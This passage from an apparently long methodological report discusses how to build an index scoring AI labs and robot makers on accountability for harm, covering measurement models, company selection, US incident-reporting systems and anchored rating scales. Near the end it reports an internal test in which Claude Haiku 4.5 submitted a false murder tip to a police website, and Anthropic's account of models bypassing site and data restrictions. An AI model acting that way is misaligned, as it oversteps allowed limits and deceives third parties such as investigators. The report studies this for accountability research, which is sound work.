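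Companies also dispute whether a harm is theirs to remedy. B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* applies the Guiding Principles' distinction between causing a harm, contributing to it and being only directly linked to it to technology companies. Under Principle 22, companies that cause or contribute to a harm should provide remedy or help provide it, but those only linked to the harm have no such responsibility. In the lawsuits over Character.AI's companion chatbots, one family called Google a "co-creator" because it had supplied money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models.

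An index needs a rule for disputes over whether a company contributed to harm. It could score remedy only where a court, a regulator or the company has accepted that the company contributed, and list contested cases separately. But a company could then keep a case out of its score by settling early without admitting anything.

### Symptoms or components

Two models describe how the parts of a score relate to the whole, and the choice between them affects nearly every later test of the index.

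In the symptom model, which statisticians call reflective, one hidden trait causes all the scores. A test of arithmetic works this way, since pupils who are good at arithmetic tend to get more of every kind of question right. If T is the trait, the scores on two questions are:

x₁ = λ₁T + e₁

x₂ = λ₂T + e₂

Here λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly each score depends on the trait, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated errors. The covariance of the two scores is λ₁λ₂ × Var(T), so if both λs are positive, the scores must be positively correlated. A question that doesn't correlate with the others is probably a bad one, and the researcher can drop it without changing what the test measures.

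In the component model, which statisticians call formative, the parts together make up the thing. The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income in this way. The equation now runs in the other direction, from the parts to the total:

H = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Nothing in this equation requires the parts to correlate. Dropping one of them, however, changes what H means.

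Harm accountability fits the component model much better, because a company can be good at one part and terrible at another. DeepSeek, for example, showed fast correction but almost no answerability when it quickly closed its exposed database without replying to the researchers from the security firm Wiz who had found it. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers had resorted to mass emails and guessed LinkedIn profiles.

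Applying the wrong model could badly distort a company's score. Across the three invented companies, the scores for prevention are 4, 2 and 1 and those for remedy are 0, 3 and 2, a correlation of about −0.79. Three companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but if a larger sample showed the same correlation, a researcher using the symptom model would conclude that remedy was a faulty measure and drop it. Company A's score would then rise from 70 to 93 out of 100 (2.80 / 0.75 = 3.73, and 3.73 / 4 = 0.93), because the index would no longer include Company A's failure to give injured people anything.

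The symptom model has some appeal because conscientious managers or a large budget might improve all five subdimensions at once. Consistent with this, Anthropic leads in five of the AI Safety Index's six domains and Mistral fails in five. But that pattern could also arise because some companies document everything better, or because the same reviewers graded several domains and carried over a general impression. Even if a common cause exists, good prevention cannot replace compensation once someone has been injured. The component model allows the subdimensions to correlate but does not require them to.

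Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that rises as items correlate more strongly, is therefore not a valid test of the whole index. The weights have to come from an argument about what matters, not from correlations. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for deriving weights from correlations, would give remedy a negative weight if applied to the three invented companies, so a company would lose points for compensating people.

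The symptom model is still useful within a subdimension. Three indicators of whether a claims process works should agree fairly well, and if one doesn't, its wording is worth rechecking. Raters have to agree with each other under either model, since two people scoring the same evidence on remedy are measuring the same thing.

### Checking the list

Content validity is the extent to which the indicators cover everything in the definition and nothing outside it. Checking it depends mainly on argument, because no statistic can reveal that a topic is missing from the data.

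One way to check an index's list of categories is to compare it with existing frameworks. Mushkani does this for the Pluralism Index, whose accountability section covers redress and published analyses of incidents. The comparison helps guard against eccentric categories, but it would not catch an omission common to all the frameworks.

Another approach is to ask outsiders, as the consultation *Responsible AI Data Points* does by inviting people to say whether each proposed data point "captures the right concept". This should catch items that don't belong, but it is less good at finding gaps, because respondents mostly react to the items they are shown. The only data point under internal accountability is whether a company has an executive in charge of AI, and none of the data points covers incidents or compensation, so respondents would have to raise those subjects in the general comments.

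Index builders can check for gaps more rigorously by taking a few real incidents, listing everything the company did or failed to do, and seeing whether each fact has a place in the index. To find double counting, they can change one fact about an imaginary company and see how many scores move. To find indicators that measure something other than accountability, they can ask whether a company could raise its score on each one without making any difference to people at risk or already hurt.

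The Future of Life Institute's index is a good test case because it is unusually detailed. It covers prevention thoroughly but has an obvious gap in remedy. The grading sheet for Governance and Accountability describes the domain as an audit of "meaningful accountability for the real-world impacts" of AI systems, but the indicators cover only company structure and whistleblowing. A company could therefore earn an A in this domain without ever having compensated anyone for harm.

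The institute set out to assess safety practices, and whistleblowing and company structure both have some bearing on accountability. Whistleblowers give regulators and courts information that they would otherwise lack. A company can also set up a body with power over its managers. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose and remove a growing share of the board. The simplest way to close the gap would be to rename the domain "governance". In describing its methods, the institute also defines this domain with the same sentence that the grading sheets use for Information Sharing, apparently by mistake. Reviewers need one agreed definition before they can tell what the domain leaves out.

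The institute narrowed the wider gap in 2026 by adding the indicator on major incidents and companies' responses, but this also increased the double counting. Disclosure of incidents now earns credit in Current Harms, in Information Sharing and, as part of risk governance, in Safety Frameworks, so a company that began publishing good incident reports could gain in all three domains. That might be defensible, since disclosure is important, but the honest way to make it count for more is to give it a larger weight. Reviewers can adjust the weights within a domain, but one who grades only Current Harms cannot control the credit that colleagues give elsewhere.

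A single event can also count twice. The sheets list the alleged use of Anthropic's Claude in a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, under both major incidents and military use. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

Some of the evidence on whistleblowing isn't about AI. The indicator is meant to measure whether staff feel able to raise AI safety concerns, but Google's entry includes a sales employee's claim that the company punished her for reporting a manager's sexual remarks to clients. A tribunal dismissed her claims. Alibaba's entry describes the company's dismissal of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault. Such evidence is indirect but has some value, because a company that punishes people for reporting assault may well punish them for reporting dangerous software. However, large companies will have more of these cases than small ones because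 they have more employees and get more press coverage.

### Indicators about the index's own publisher

Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern the institute itself, one on its survey and the other on the October 2025 superintelligence statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

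The institute organised that statement, according to both Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and the institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The index's definition of the indicator mentions a broad coalition of supporters but not the organiser. Hardin also lists Stuart Russell, one of the index's seven reviewers, among the signatories. It is unclear whether Russell graded Information Sharing, but it would have been better to mention the connection, since the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

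There is a decent case for the survey indicator. Bovens describes accountability as a forum asking questions and an actor answering them, and the institute asked 35 detailed questions on matters of public concern. The answers can be unflattering, as OpenAI's was on incident reporting. A company that declines to answer avoids that exposure, so it seems odd to treat its silence as neutral.

The institute is only one of many outsiders with questions, so a company might skip its survey but cooperate fully with regulators, or complete it while ignoring everyone the company has injured. Companies that respond already benefit, because their answers give reviewers more evidence in other domains. A better indicator for a harm-accountability index would measure whether a company answers detailed questions from independent outsiders in general, with the survey as one piece of evidence among several.

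The argument for the superintelligence indicator depends on the index's broad aim. If superintelligence could be catastrophic, a company's willingness to accept limits on building it helps show how responsible the company is. A chief executive who endorses such limits may also have something to lose, so the endorsement is more informative than a vague statement of concern. Russell argues in the announcement that the proposal simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers consider dangerous.

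But the indicator measures support for one campaign's wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, under strict conditions, and neither statement counts as an endorsement. The sheet counts six current Anthropic employees who signed, although a private signature is weak evidence of the company's conduct. An indicator could instead record whether a company has committed to stopping under stated conditions. That would measure restraint without requiring companies to join their assessor's campaign. It would still belong in a safety index, not in one about harm from existing products.

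If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, these two indicators would make up 3.3 percent of the total (two tenths of one sixth), almost as much as the 3.5 percent for the two indicators on conduct after harm. Their actual effect was probably smaller. Z.ai returned the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both received a D for Information Sharing.

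But even a small effect can change a close ranking. If all seven reviewers graded the domain and one raised Z.ai's grade in it by a third of a grade, or 0.3 points, Z.ai's overall score would rise by about 0.007 (0.3 / 7 / 6). Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

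## Choosing companies, and bringing robot makers into the same index

After deciding what to measure, the builders of an index have to choose a unit, which is whatever gets its own row in the results, and an entry rule, which is the test a company must pass to be included. Both choices are harder when the index covers robots, because several companies usually share responsibility for one machine.

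### What gets its own row

An index could score a parent company, a subsidiary, a product or a single AI model. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which builds AI models, and Waymo, which runs robotaxis. A score for Alphabet combines robotaxi crashes with chatbot failures, so it isn't much use to a Waymo passenger. Scoring only Google DeepMind leaves out the crashes.

Existing indexes are not very consistent about which part of a company they score. The Future of Life Institute grades Meta as a whole company, but grades Google and Alibaba under the names of the divisions that build their AI. Even so, its evidence on Google DeepMind includes a dispute with a Google sales employee. Wan and colleagues score each company on one flagship model, which the company and the team choose together based on its cost, capabilities and effect on society. This saves a lot of work, but a company could document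 its flagship thoroughly and disclose nothing about an older, cheaper model that more people use.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for acknowledgements of AI risks. It credited a parent company with a subsidiary's document only if the document clearly represented the parent's position too. A harm-accountability index needs a rule like this for accidents as well as policies. Otherwise a parent could get credit for its subsidiary's safety policy while keeping the subsidiary's crashes off its own record.

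The best unit to score is probably the company that controls a product while people are using it, since that company can stop the product and find out what went wrong. The publisher can name the parent company alongside it and count anything the parent does to help, such as paying claims. If a group puts its riskiest product into a subsidiary with hardly any money, the subsidiary's remedy score should be lower, because the people it injured could not collect.

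### Which companies get in

| Entry rule | Used by | Companies scored | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ranking, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | 9 | Robot makers; weaker models with many users |
| Invitation, plus some important companies that declined | Wan and colleagues, 2025 | 13 of 23 contacted | Ten companies that did not take part |
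| Market value | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 200 | Companies not on a stock exchange |

A capability ranking makes sense for the institute, which worries most about what the strongest models could do, but it is a poor guide to harm from products already on sale. Character.AI would be unlikely to qualify on capability, yet families have sued over its companion chatbots. The regional quota may also be the reason that last-placed Mistral is in the index, while American firms with equally weak practices and models got no grade.

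When an index invites companies to take part, those that expect to do well are more likely to accept. Wan and colleagues limited this problem by scoring some of the companies that declined, but the rest still avoided a bad score by staying out.

Market value is the hardest selection rule to manipulate. Saeri and colleagues took the 100 most valuable listed companies in the world on December 15, 2025, and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. From this sample they estimated that about 62 percent of the top thousand acknowledged no AI risk in public. Including only listed companies left out several leading AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 15 of the 200 companies develop general-purpose AI, while 186 deploy AI in some form.

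The same rule would remove much of the new robotics industry. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) reports valuations of $39 billion for the humanoid maker Figure AI and about $10 billion for its rival 1X. Skild AI, which builds AI models for robots, is worth $14 billion. All three are startups with private investors.

Builders of a harm-accountability index would do better to choose companies by how many people their products could hurt. They could include every company above a stated number of monthly users, driverless miles or robots working near people. Rough estimates would be enough, since the figure only determines which companies are included. Choosing by reported incidents would tend to leave out companies that hide their accidents and over-represent famous firms, which the press covers more closely. Whatever rule the builders choose, they should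 set it before they look at any evidence, and publish the names of eligible companies that they did not score.

### Who answers for a robot

VerWey (2026) points out in *Physical AI* that the leading international robotics association does not count self-driving cars or drones as robots. There is no reason to use that definition in an index of harm, because a robotaxi moves among people under software control and can easily kill someone.

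A chatbot mostly does harm through what people believe or do after using it. Robots can injure people directly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that they can "hit, cut, bump, maim, attack, and more". Some of the evidence is easier to handle as a result, because an injury such as a broken leg has a date, a place and a medical record. People are then more likely to dispute who caused the harm than whether it happened.

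At least four kinds of company may be involved. The maker builds the machine, the model supplier provides the AI that controls it, an integrator fits the robot into a particular workplace, and an operator runs it day to day. One company can fill several of these roles. The Physical AI Safety Institute lists Nvidia's Isaac GR00T as the model for NEURA Robotics' 4NE-1 humanoid. 1X sells its NEO humanoid for homes, but according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, the robot works autonomously only 60 to 70 percent of the time, and a remote worker in a virtual-reality headset handles the rest. If a NEO dropped a pan of boiling water on someone, the family could not tell whether the model, a motor or the remote worker was at fault.

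American law used to draw a fairly clear line here. Makers were strictly liable for defective products, while an injured person had to prove that a service provider had been negligent. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes how this line is blurring as companies sell robots as a service, with remote monitoring and software updates, and courts apply product liability to the software. An index shouldn't rely on the label either. It can ask each company about the things that company controls, as in this invented scheme:

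| Role | Controls | After an injury, did the company... |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Hardware, built-in limits, repairs | fix every robot with the same fault? |
| Model supplier | The AI model and its updates | help the investigation and warn its other customers? |
| Integrator | Setup at a particular site | check its other sites for the same mistake? |
| Operator | Daily use, supervision, remote staff | report the injury and offer a way to claim? |

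The scheme is fair to the companies, but all four could score well while sending an injured person from one to the next. The index therefore needs another indicator, applied to every company, for whether the company accepts a complaint about the robot, passes it to the right partner and keeps the case open until someone decides it. Ranking Digital Rights drafted a similar question for services that run on another firm's AI model.

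### What the mandatory reports record

US law requires companies to report many accidents to the government, which gives robotics a kind of evidence that is scarce for chatbots. Three federal agencies collect most of the useful reports, but none designed its system for scoring companies.

The crash-reporting order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the most detailed. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules, which bind 106 named manufacturers and operators. The rules cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone,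 sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies report many minor crashes monthly.

NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year and publishes the data every month, minus personal details and some business secrets. For an index, this is a great improvement on whatever a company chooses to put on its website. But there are several traps:

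- The reports contain allegations. A company must file as soon as it hears of a possible crash, before anyone has verified it, and it can leave things out, as the robotaxi firm Cruise did in 2023.
- Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, so a gap in the data could mean either a safe month or a missing report. NHTSA does check police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report.
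- Two companies involved in the same crash need not both report it unless they have different information. A maker's count may therefore be low because its partner, the operator, filed the reports.
- Driver-assistance crashes that only required a tow are no longer reportable, a change that Consumer Reports criticised. A count that includes earlier years could fall for this reason alone.

The order's crash data also miss harm without a collision. They would not include a patient who died because a driverless car delayed the ambulance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, including cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

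NHTSA lists recalls in a separate public database, and they are good evidence of whether a company corrects problems. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis whose software could ignore road closure signs, according to The Legal 500. Neither crash reports nor recalls show whether the company compensated anyone.

The main source of data on workplace robot accidents is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Employers must report every work-related death, and every injury that leads to an inpatient hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* leaves out the deaths, which OSHA publishes elsewhere, and covers only employers under federal jurisdiction. Some states, such as Washington, run their own systems. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Washington's labour department issued safety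 advice in 2019 after accidents with laser-guided forklifts and demolition robots, one of them fatal. An analyst using only the federal severe-injury data would miss such cases. According to AI Analytics, OSHA itself has found substantial underreporting.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified only 77 robot accidents in the federal severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022, fewer than ten a year. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos, and mobile robots caused the other 23. The count probably misses some of the country's serious robot injuries. As of 2019, the injury data had no standard code for robots, so a researcher could easily overlook a case in which the employer had written "machine".

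A bigger problem for an index of robot makers is that the employer files the report. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises an OSHA case from 2019 in which a worker entered a machine to fix a laser. The summary gives the date, the time and the injury, but not the name of the company that built the arm, so an index can't use it to score the maker. Employers also keep logs of less serious injuries, and the narrative of each case might sometimes identify the machine.

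The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including surgical robots. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again, usually within 30 days. The reports name the device and its maker but don't establish that the device was to blame. The FDA also warns against using them to compare event rates between devices, because it doesn't know how often surgeons use each one. Perlo and colleagues describe an autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake. A device report could record the event, but the hospital and the maker might still blame each other. A household humanoid falls outside the system unless its maker sells it for a medical purpose.

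| Agency | Who reports | Main use for an index | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Named vehicle makers and operators | Crashes by company | Mileage; harm without a crash |
| OSHA | Employers | Serious injuries at work | Maker's name; many state cases |
| FDA | Device makers, importers and hospitals | Injuries and malfunctions by device | Number of uses; proof of cause |

Home humanoids have no equivalent of the crash-reporting order, so evidence about them tends to come out by chance. Figure AI's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company after it dismissed him. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, describes Gruendel's claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door and that executives treated his warnings as obstacles. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls the allegations false.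 Scorers can record his claims as unproven allegations, but they can't assume that rivals without a whistleblower are safer.

### From counts to rates

A company with more robots will usually have more accidents, so raw counts penalise size. The obvious solution is a rate:

accident rate = number of accidents / amount of use

NHTSA supplies only the numerator of this fraction, so the mileage has to come from the company. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it declined, explaining that the order is an early-warning system and not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

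Suppose the invented Company B publishes its mileage. Last year, its robotaxis drove 20 million miles without a human driver, and it reported 12 crashes that sent someone to hospital. Its rate is 12 / 20 = 0.6 such crashes per million miles. Twelve is a small number, so luck affects the rate. If the crashes were independent of each other, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, so a competitor with a rate of 0.9 is not clearly more dangerous.

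The miles used to calculate a crash rate must cover the same vehicles, places and dates as the crashes. Even then, the rate depends on where the cars drive, because freeways and city streets have different risks. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reported that Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A change like that could alter a company's crash rate even if its software stayed the same.

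For a humanoid, the natural unit is the robot-hour, one robot working for one hour. Most makers publish no data from which to calculate it. When Tesla reported results in July 2026, it gave investors no figure for the number of Optimus robots from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) found that most public evidence on humanoids still describes pilots, and that 1X had talked of testing a robot in a few hundred to a few thousand homes.

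A range that wide makes the rate useless. Suppose the invented Company C has one known injury and between 300 and 3,000 robots, each working 500 hours a year. Total use is between 150,000 and 1.5 million hours, so the rate is anywhere from 0.7 to 6.7 injuries per million hours.

A record with no injuries wouldn't help much either. If injuries happen at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in H hours is e^(−rH), which falls to 5 percent when rH is about 3. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, zero injuries in 150,000 hours therefore rules out only rates above 3 / 150,000, or 20 per million hours. At that rate, 100 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would injure four people a year on average. The index should leave Company C's rate blank and instead score whether the company publishes its robot-hours, which it presumably knows.

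### Ratings and promises that come close

A few existing ratings cover parts of what a harm-accountability index would measure in robot makers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, tests whether driver-assistance systems keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine car brands and groups. IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. It does not appear to have run another round since.

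To get the top rating of "good", a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands and use several kinds of increasingly insistent alerts, among other things. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Lexus's Teammate as the only acceptable system, and GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two systems as the only marginal ones. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) were both rated poor. IIHS rates systems rather than companies, which suits car buyers and means it doesn't have to average Nissan's two results. It also tests the cars itself, so a company can't raise its rating with a well-written policy. But the ratings cover only prevention, so a carmaker could get a "good" and still fight every injured driver in court.

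*Don't be evil?*, a 2019 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, ranked 50 technology companies by the risk that they would contribute to autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *New report looks at the role of tech companies* lists the three criteria: whether a company develops relevant technology, whether it works on relevant military projects, and whether it has committed not to contribute to such weapons. The companies came from 12 countries and included makers of ground robots and drones. Seven, including Google, earned the "best practice" rating, while Amazon and Microsoft were among those rated highest risk.

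Google's rating is out of date. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind was among several AI companies that abandoned earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. In 2026, the institute added an indicator on military use to its own index. This indicator updates part of PAX's work for nine AI companies but covers no robot makers. Scores based on a company's promises should probably expire unless someone checks that the promises are still in force.

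Robot makers have also made at least one prominent promise. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. Ventresca (2022) reported in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* that they also promised to review how customers intended to use the robots.

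The pledge doesn't cover other kinds of robot, and the companies that signed it said they had no objection to technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the signatories could still work with armed forces. Tesla didn't sign, nor did Ghost Robotics, whose robots were to patrol the US-Mexico border. The campaign had also noted that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has a subsidiary that develops tanks and unmanned weapon systems. The pledge counts in Boston Dynamics' favour if the index scores that company alone, but it seems to mean little if the index scores Hyundai.

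Signing the pledge should therefore add very little to a company's score in a harm-accountability index. A company should get more credit for showing that it has turned down customers or cut off support to someone who mounted a gun on its robot. This would count only towards prevention, since the pledge does nothing for anyone a robot has already hurt.

### One index or several

One reason to put AI labs and robot makers in the same index is that the industries are merging. Tesla sells driver-assistance software and is developing robotaxis and humanoid robots, and VerWey notes that OpenAI reportedly reopened its robotics division in 2025. A shared index would also let readers see whether people hurt by chatbots find it harder to get compensation than people hurt by robotaxis, a difference that separate indexes could easily miss.

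Scores are hard to compare across these companies because the evidence differs so much. A robotaxi operator must report a serious crash within five days, so a high disclosure score might only reflect the law. Humanoid makers are still writing safety standards for their robots in industrial settings, and in *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, Drew reports a rift among roboticists over how strict to be. This makes it hard to say what a prevention score of 3 would mean across a chatbot, a car and a humanoid.

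As a compromise, an index could use the same indicators for every company on investigation and correction, remedy, and answerability to outsiders, because an injured person needs much the same from any company. Prevention and incident disclosure could have separate indicators for each sector, and the publisher would compare those scores only within a sector.

In the invented example, the core carries 60 percent of the weight. Rescaling those three weights to add up to 100 percent gives these results:

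| Invented company | All five subdimensions | Common core only |
|---|---|---|
| A (AI lab) | 70 | 50 |
| B (robotaxi operator) | 61 | 69 |
| C (humanoid maker) | 36 | 44 |

Company A leads on the full index, but Company B leads on the core by 19 points. Company A's advantage comes entirely from prevention, disclosure and answerability, and the first two are the hardest subdimensions to compare across sectors. The core result is easier to defend, but it gives no credit for preventing accidents, so the publisher should print the sector scores next to it. Newspapers will probably turn the core scores into a single ranking anyway, which is another reason to base those scores only on questions that every company can fairly be asked.

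## Writing indicators and anchored scales

Once the builders of an index have chosen their questions, they have to decide what answers a rater can give. The invented indicator for incident disclosure was whether a company publishes the date, severity and cause of each serious incident. A company might publish the date and cause but not the severity, or report nine incidents fully and hide a tenth. Two raters who could only answer yes or no might guess differently about whether the builders would count such partial disclosure as a yes.

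The builders could split the question into several smaller ones or write a scale with steps between yes and no. The published indexes include examples of both.

### Four kinds of scale

| Scale | Used by | Boundaries between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Foundation Model Transparency Index | 1 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 (none, partial, full) | Ranking Digital Rights | 2 |
| Seven percentages, from 0 to 100 | SaferAI | 6 |
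| Letters, from A+ to F | AI Safety Index | 12 |

Raters can disagree at every boundary, so scales with fewer boundaries usually produce more agreement. They also record less.

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent for documenting such a post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it, and the median company got zero. A yes-or-no scale would give the three companies at 25 percent the same score as either Anthropic or the companies that had nothing. A three-step scale would separate the groups well enough, and the other four percentages on SaferAI's scale add little here.

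More agreement between raters doesn't always mean less error, because a disagreement on a yes-or-no question shifts the score by a full point. Suppose two raters disagree on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. Their scores differ by an average of 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 points per question. If two raters instead use a scale from 0 to 4, where each step is a quarter of a point, and differ by one step on 40 percent of questions, the average gap is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 points. The second pair looks much worse on a simple count of agreements, but their scores are no further apart on average.

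The Transparency Index gets its detail from 100 narrow questions. This works well for disclosure, where a document either contains a figure or doesn't, but less well for conduct, because a company can do most of what an injured person needs and still miss one part.

At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers give each whole domain a single letter grade. They can take account of something nobody foresaw when writing the indicators, but if one reviewer gives a B and another a D, it is hard to find out which fact they disagreed about. That difficulty comes from grading a whole domain by judgement, not from using letters, which can also be given to separate criteria. Stelling and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Alaga and colleagues for a rubric that grades each of seven criteria from A to F.

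SaferAI provides a written description of each point on its percentage scale, but the descriptions mostly depend on the rater's impression. A company gets 50 percent for "decent information" and 75 percent for "substantial detail", and Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp. They reduce the problem by using checklists and taking a second look at every score. The descriptions could instead state what the company did.

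### Scales anchored in behaviour

The psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall developed this approach in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), a study of how to rate nurses. Supervisors had been using scales with labels such as "good" and "average", which different people could interpret differently. Smith and Kendall replaced the labels with examples of what a nurse might do. The result is called a behaviourally anchored rating scale.

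In Smith and Kendall's method, head nurses named the qualities that mattered and wrote examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each one. Other head nurses then sorted the examples back under the qualities without seeing the original headings. Smith and Kendall dropped any example that these nurses sorted inconsistently. Finally, judges rated how good or bad each remaining example was, and only the examples they broadly agreed on went onto the scale.

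An index's builders could easily borrow the sorting step. They could write about 40 examples of what companies do after an accident and ask accident investigators, injury lawyers and regulators to sort them into the five subdimensions. Recall notices would probably be hard to sort, since they tell owners about a fault and also offer to fix it. It is better to find such problems before scoring any companies.

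The evidence that anchors improve ratings is limited, though anchors are widely used. *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis, 1975) reviewed the early research and found little sign that these scales were more reliable or less lenient than simpler ones. *Performance Rating* (Landy and Farr, 1980) concluded that a scale's format made little difference and suggested that researchers stop comparing formats.

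Most of that research was about supervisors rating people they knew, often from memory. Raters of companies work from documents and can look up whether an event happened, so anchors may help them more, although this is an untested guess. Even if anchors don't improve agreement, a company that gets a 2 can see what it would have had to do to get a 3, and can challenge the score with evidence that it did it.

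### A first draft for incident disclosure

The scale below is invented. It covers how promptly a company reports an incident, how complete its account is, whom it tells, and whether outsiders can check the account.

| Score | Draft anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company tells no outsider, or confirms the incident only after someone else exposes it |
| 1 | The company tells an outsider, but late or without important facts |
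| 2 | The company promptly gives a full account to the people affected and the authorities |
| 3 | The company also publishes the date, harm and cause |
| 4 | The company also lets an independent outsider check the account |

The steps are cumulative, so a company that publishes an excellent report without informing the injured person directly stays at 1. Scoring the four things separately and averaging them, as some people would prefer, would let a company make up for hiding an accident from its victim by informing the press promptly.

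The draft seems clear enough until someone applies it to real cases.

### Cruise, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled its case against Cruise in September 2024, describes what the company reported. The rules at the time required a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day. Cruise filed its first report on October 3 and the update on October 11. Neither mentioned the dragging, although NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, 32 days after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise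 knew about it when filing the first two reports.

Before filing the first report, however, Cruise had given NHTSA a video that included the dragging. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company. Engadget's *GM's Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details* describes a law firm's account of Cruise's October 3 meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and other officials. In that account, executives played the video over a bad internet connection, which hid the dragging, and didn't mention it even though they knew about it.

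Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, write a plan for correcting its reporting, and give NHTSA regular data on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. After a review of its older reports, Cruise added missing details about four other crashes, none of them severe. California suspended its licence (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*), and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars (IMPO, *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash*). The recall matters for investigation and correction, but it shouldn't change the disclosure score.

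On the draft scale, one careful rater would give Cruise a 1 because its reports left out the worst part of the accident. Another could give it a 2 because the regulator had the whole video within a day. Both would be following the anchors, because the anchors don't define a "full account".

### Anthropic, October 2026

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

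The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the police department's timeline. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police announced the tip publicly before Anthropic published its report on October 9, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

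Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which its models ran commands on someone else's server, submitted real forms or got around restrictions on data. The company said these had minimal real-world impact. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

Three raters could give three different scores on the draft scale:

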